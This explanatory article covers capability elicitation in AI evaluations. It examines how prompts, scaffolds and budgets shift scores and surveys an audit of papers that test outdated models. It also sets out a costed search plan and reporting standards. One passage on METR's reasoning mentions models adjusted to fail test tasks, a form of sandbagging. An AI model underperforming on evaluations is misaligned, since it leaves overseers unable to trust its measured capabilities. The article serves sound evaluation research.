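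Uneven elicitation effort across models can distort a trend as well as a single score. In the paper, the time horizon, meaning the length of task a model completes successfully half the time, doubled about every 207 days. If weak elicitation halved one model's measured horizon, that model would appear about seven months further behind on the trend than it is.

The researchers also used limited computation. More than 80% of successful runs cost less than a tenth of what a human expert would have charged. Most models stopped improving well before they reached their token limits, so raising the limits alone would probably have improved the scores little. But a scaffold that used the tokens differently, for example by making several attempts and choosing the best, might have raised them.

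*A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that AISI's staff use. They establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot study and guard against leaks between development and test tasks. They also report techniques that failed, so that colleagues don't repeat them. Researchers are expected to try every prompting technique that could help, but the summary doesn't specify how many configurations to test. AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would.

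Government guidance on benchmark tests is still new. In early 2026, NIST announced in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that it was seeking comments on a first draft of its practices for automated tests of language models. The practices are voluntary, as Princeton University researchers note in their comment on the draft. In July, NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, issued a best-practice document that does not cover how to build an evaluation or interpret its results. It also leaves out tests of agents, where the scaffold matters most. For these it refers evaluators to NIST's draft, METR's protocol and the work of Rabanser and colleagues.

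### What published studies test

Academic papers also make claims about what AI can do, and many of them test old models. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) compared the best model tested in each of 12,668 papers on medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning with the best one available when the researchers ran their tests. The median gap was 10.45 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The abstract still gives an earlier figure of 10.85. Starace repeats that figure and gives the number of papers as 4,766, but that is the number whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could analyse.

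The research group Epoch AI builds this index from many benchmarks, using a statistical model that estimates each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so the median gap is about half the difference between them. The best available score rose by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the gap equals roughly ten months of progress. The gap also widened by about 4 points a year.

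The size of the gap depends heavily on the assumed test dates. Only 18% of the full texts give the date when researchers tested the model. For the rest, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication. Assuming no delay raises the median gap to 14.84 points, and assuming a year lowers it to 3.83. Among the 746 usable papers that give a date, the median is 3.52. That may be too low for the whole literature, because medical researchers give dates much more often than researchers who test coding. The assumed model version has a smaller effect. Many papers name only "ChatGPT", which they treated as GPT-3.5, and choosing the version by date instead gives a median of 9.01.

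The gap reflects only which model the researchers chose, not how well they elicited it. For each benchmark, Epoch uses the highest score a model has achieved under any settings, so a paper that tested the best available model with a poor prompt and no tools would have a gap of zero. Any loss from weak elicitation is in addition to the 10.45 points.

Readers usually cannot estimate that loss, because the papers leave out the settings. In the full texts, 72% of papers describe their prompting strategy. But only 21% of those that test a model capable of extended reasoning report whether it was on, and only 5.6% of those that test a model capable of using tools report whether it had any. Of 3,052 papers, 36 disclose every setting that applied to their model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw a conclusion about AI in general rather than about the model tested.

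The percentages are approximate because a language model extracted these details and the full texts came only from papers with accessible files. The audit also doesn't show that any paper's conclusion is wrong, since a newer model might fail the same task. But a doctor who reads that "AI" cannot diagnose a disease often can't tell whether the finding applies to the system in the hospital.

### Comparable, realistic or maximal

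Evaluators disagree about which configuration to use partly because they want scores for different purposes. Someone who wants to compare models has good reason to test them all with the same prompt, scaffold and budget. If one model then scores higher, it is not because one team worked harder than another. Using the same configuration also takes little work, because the evaluator sets up the test only once.

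But identical settings can still favour one model. On Starace's harder questions, a different model led under each scaffold, so the choice of standard scaffold would have decided which model came first. Evaluators can instead spend the same effort on each model, such as a week of an engineer's time and a fixed number of tokens, and compare the best results. This is fairer to a model that needs an unusual scaffold, but the result then depends on how well the engineers know each model.

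A company that plans to use a model needs test results from realistic settings, because its staff will not spend three weeks tuning a prompt. The tasks have to be realistic too. Batalis points out that a model may be able to find errors that evaluators have added to published laboratory protocols, but this is not direct evidence that it can help someone whose experiment has failed. Realistic settings are hard to choose before release, when nobody has records of how people use the model, and they go out of date afterwards as people learn what works and change their prompts.

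METR gives three reasons for safety evaluations to elicit as much of a model's capability as possible. Someone may steal the model or otherwise get the chance to fine-tune it. If a company releases it widely, many users will try many approaches. And a developer might have adjusted the model to fail the particular tasks in the test, which is harder to get away with if evaluators try to make it succeed. A forum post, *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, adds that outside evaluators should have access to a version trained only to be helpful, with no filters on its answers.

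The objection to maximal elicitation is that it takes too much work and has no clear stopping point. An engineer can always try another scaffold, and spending a month on every model is a serious burden when companies release new ones every few weeks. Some of that work may also be wasted if it produces a score that no real attacker could reach.

AISI's approach partly answers this objection. AISI considers how attackers differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. An evaluator concerned about an amateur with a small budget can stop after trying public scaffolds and ordinary prompts, but one concerned about a government's hackers has to search much further. Choosing a particular attacker limits the search, and the evaluator can then add a margin for better techniques. In its guidelines, METR likewise aims for moderate effort and asks evaluators to declare that their safety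 margin is sufficient.

The objection still holds for the strongest attackers, who can outspend any evaluator. A company worried about them cannot rely on a low score, however long its staff have searched. It needs safeguards that would work even if the model were more capable than the score suggests. For weaker attackers, a limited search costs less than the objection suggests, as a worked plan shows.

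### A plan for 139 tasks

Starace's plan for 139 GAIA questions called for 417 runs for each pairing of a model with a scaffold, and 6,255 runs for all fifteen pairings. Suppose an evaluator wants to use the same questions to study one model much more thoroughly, varying ten settings with three values each:

- prompt wording
- worked examples
- scaffold
- tools
- reasoning effort
- temperature
- token budget
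- handling of old text when the conversation grows too long
- number of answers the model may submit
- instructions for checking an answer

The evaluator first sets aside 80 questions (30 from Level 1 and 50 from Level 2) and uses the other 59 for development.

| Step | Calculation | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: one standard configuration, three times on the held-out tasks | 1 × 80 × 3 | 240 |
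| Screen: a pairwise covering array on the development tasks | 14 × 59 | 826 |
| Search: two rounds of 12 new configurations on the development tasks | 24 × 59 | 1,416 |
| Retest: the best configuration after the screen and after each round, three times on the held-out tasks | 3 × 80 × 3 | 720 |
| Control: a weak model under the same three configurations | 3 × 80 | 240 |
| Control: the tested model under the same three configurations, without task-specific hints | 3 × 80 | 240 |
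| Typical score: five runs of each held-out task, each with a new random configuration | 80 × 5 | 400 |
| Total | | 4,082 |

The screen only has to find good starting points, since 14 results are too few to rank the ten settings. It also cannot reliably separate similar configurations, because the difference between two configurations on 59 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points under the variances assumed earlier for prompts and tasks. The evaluator therefore keeps the best three configurations.

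In the first round of the search, the evaluator reads the failed runs of those three configurations and writes four new versions of each. The second round starts from the best three found so far. The evaluator can also use the search to find combinations of three or more settings that the screen missed, and to try prompts that were not on the original list.

Increasing the number of configurations from 14 to 38 would raise the best development score by about 2 points through luck alone, so the plan retests the winners on held-out tasks. A large drop from the development score to the held-out score suggests that the search overfitted the configuration to the development tasks, which METR lists as a warning sign.

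Under the same assumptions, running each of 80 tasks three times gives a 95% interval of about ±3 points for those 80 tasks. If the evaluator treats the tasks as a sample from a wider class, the interval is nearly ±10 points. An evaluator with money left should therefore add tasks rather than repeats.

The plan's baseline allows comparison with other models tested the same way, its random configurations estimate a typical score (if the evaluator draws them to match real use), and its retests give a lower bound on the best score.

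A full factorial design has 59,049 combinations and would take 8,207,811 runs even with one attempt per task, about 2,000 times as many as the plan. At $1 a run, the plan would cost about $4,100 and the full design $8.2 million. At $10 a run, the average cost of AISI's 50-million-token runs, the plan would cost about $41,000 and the full design $82 million.

A full factorial design becomes practical if the evaluator varies only four settings, which gives 81 combinations, or 4,779 runs on the development tasks. The evaluator would see every interaction among those four settings but learn nothing about the other six. That may be a good choice when earlier tests have shown which settings matter.

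At $1 a run, skilled work costs more than the runs, so an evaluator who shortens the search to save money on computation may be cutting the smaller expense. METR's researchers valued an engineer's time at $143.61 an hour, so two to three 40-hour weeks would cost about $11,500 to $17,200. Most of that time would probably go into reading failed runs and writing new configurations.

### What to report

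Readers can judge a search only if they know what the evaluator tried. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. Registration also lets readers see later changes. For example, Starace registered a plan to use extended reasoning, so readers can see that the actual runs departed from it.

Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist for published evaluations. They suggest that journals reject a paper outright if it omits the exact model version, the kind of capability it claims to measure (such as the best available anywhere, or that of one cheap model), or whether reasoning was on. A separate specification requires the model version and the date of the test. The date seems essential, since the audit's own result depends so much on guessing it.

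For a search like the one in the plan, a report should state:

- the exact model version, the dates of the tests, and any filters between the evaluator and the model
- every configuration tried, including the failures, and whether it came from an array, a random draw or a search
- the effort spent, in runs, tokens, money and hours of skilled work, given separately for each model in a comparison
- the score of every configuration, with development and held-out results kept apart, and how the evaluator counted interrupted runs
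- the best held-out score after each stage of the search
- the claim that the evaluator thinks these results support

Each score also needs an uncertainty interval. NIST used generalised linear mixed models, which estimate the effects of AI models and questions together, to analyse results from 22 leading AI models on three benchmarks. In many cases, this approach estimated uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

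The scores after each stage show whether the search was still paying off. An imaginary evaluator who followed the plan might report these results:

| Stage | Configurations tried so far | Held-out score of the best one |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 41% |
| Screen | 15 | 52% |
| First round of search | 27 | 58% |
| Second round of search | 39 | 63% |

Batalis suggests asking of any evaluation what the researchers measured and which claims that supports. Here, the evaluator measured 63% on 80 questions under one configuration. This supports the claim that someone with the same tools and a few weeks could get the model to solve about 63% of them. The last round added 5 points, about twice the standard error of the difference on those questions, so the score was probably still rising. The evaluator has no basis for claiming that the model could not reach 75%.

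If the second round had added nothing, the evaluator could say that this way of searching had stopped producing gains, though a different team might still find some. METR asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and suggests that another team then try to beat the evaluators' score. If that team spends another three weeks and gains only a point, readers have better evidence for that claim than the declaration alone. If it gains 20 points, the evaluator has to revise the score and widen the safety margin.
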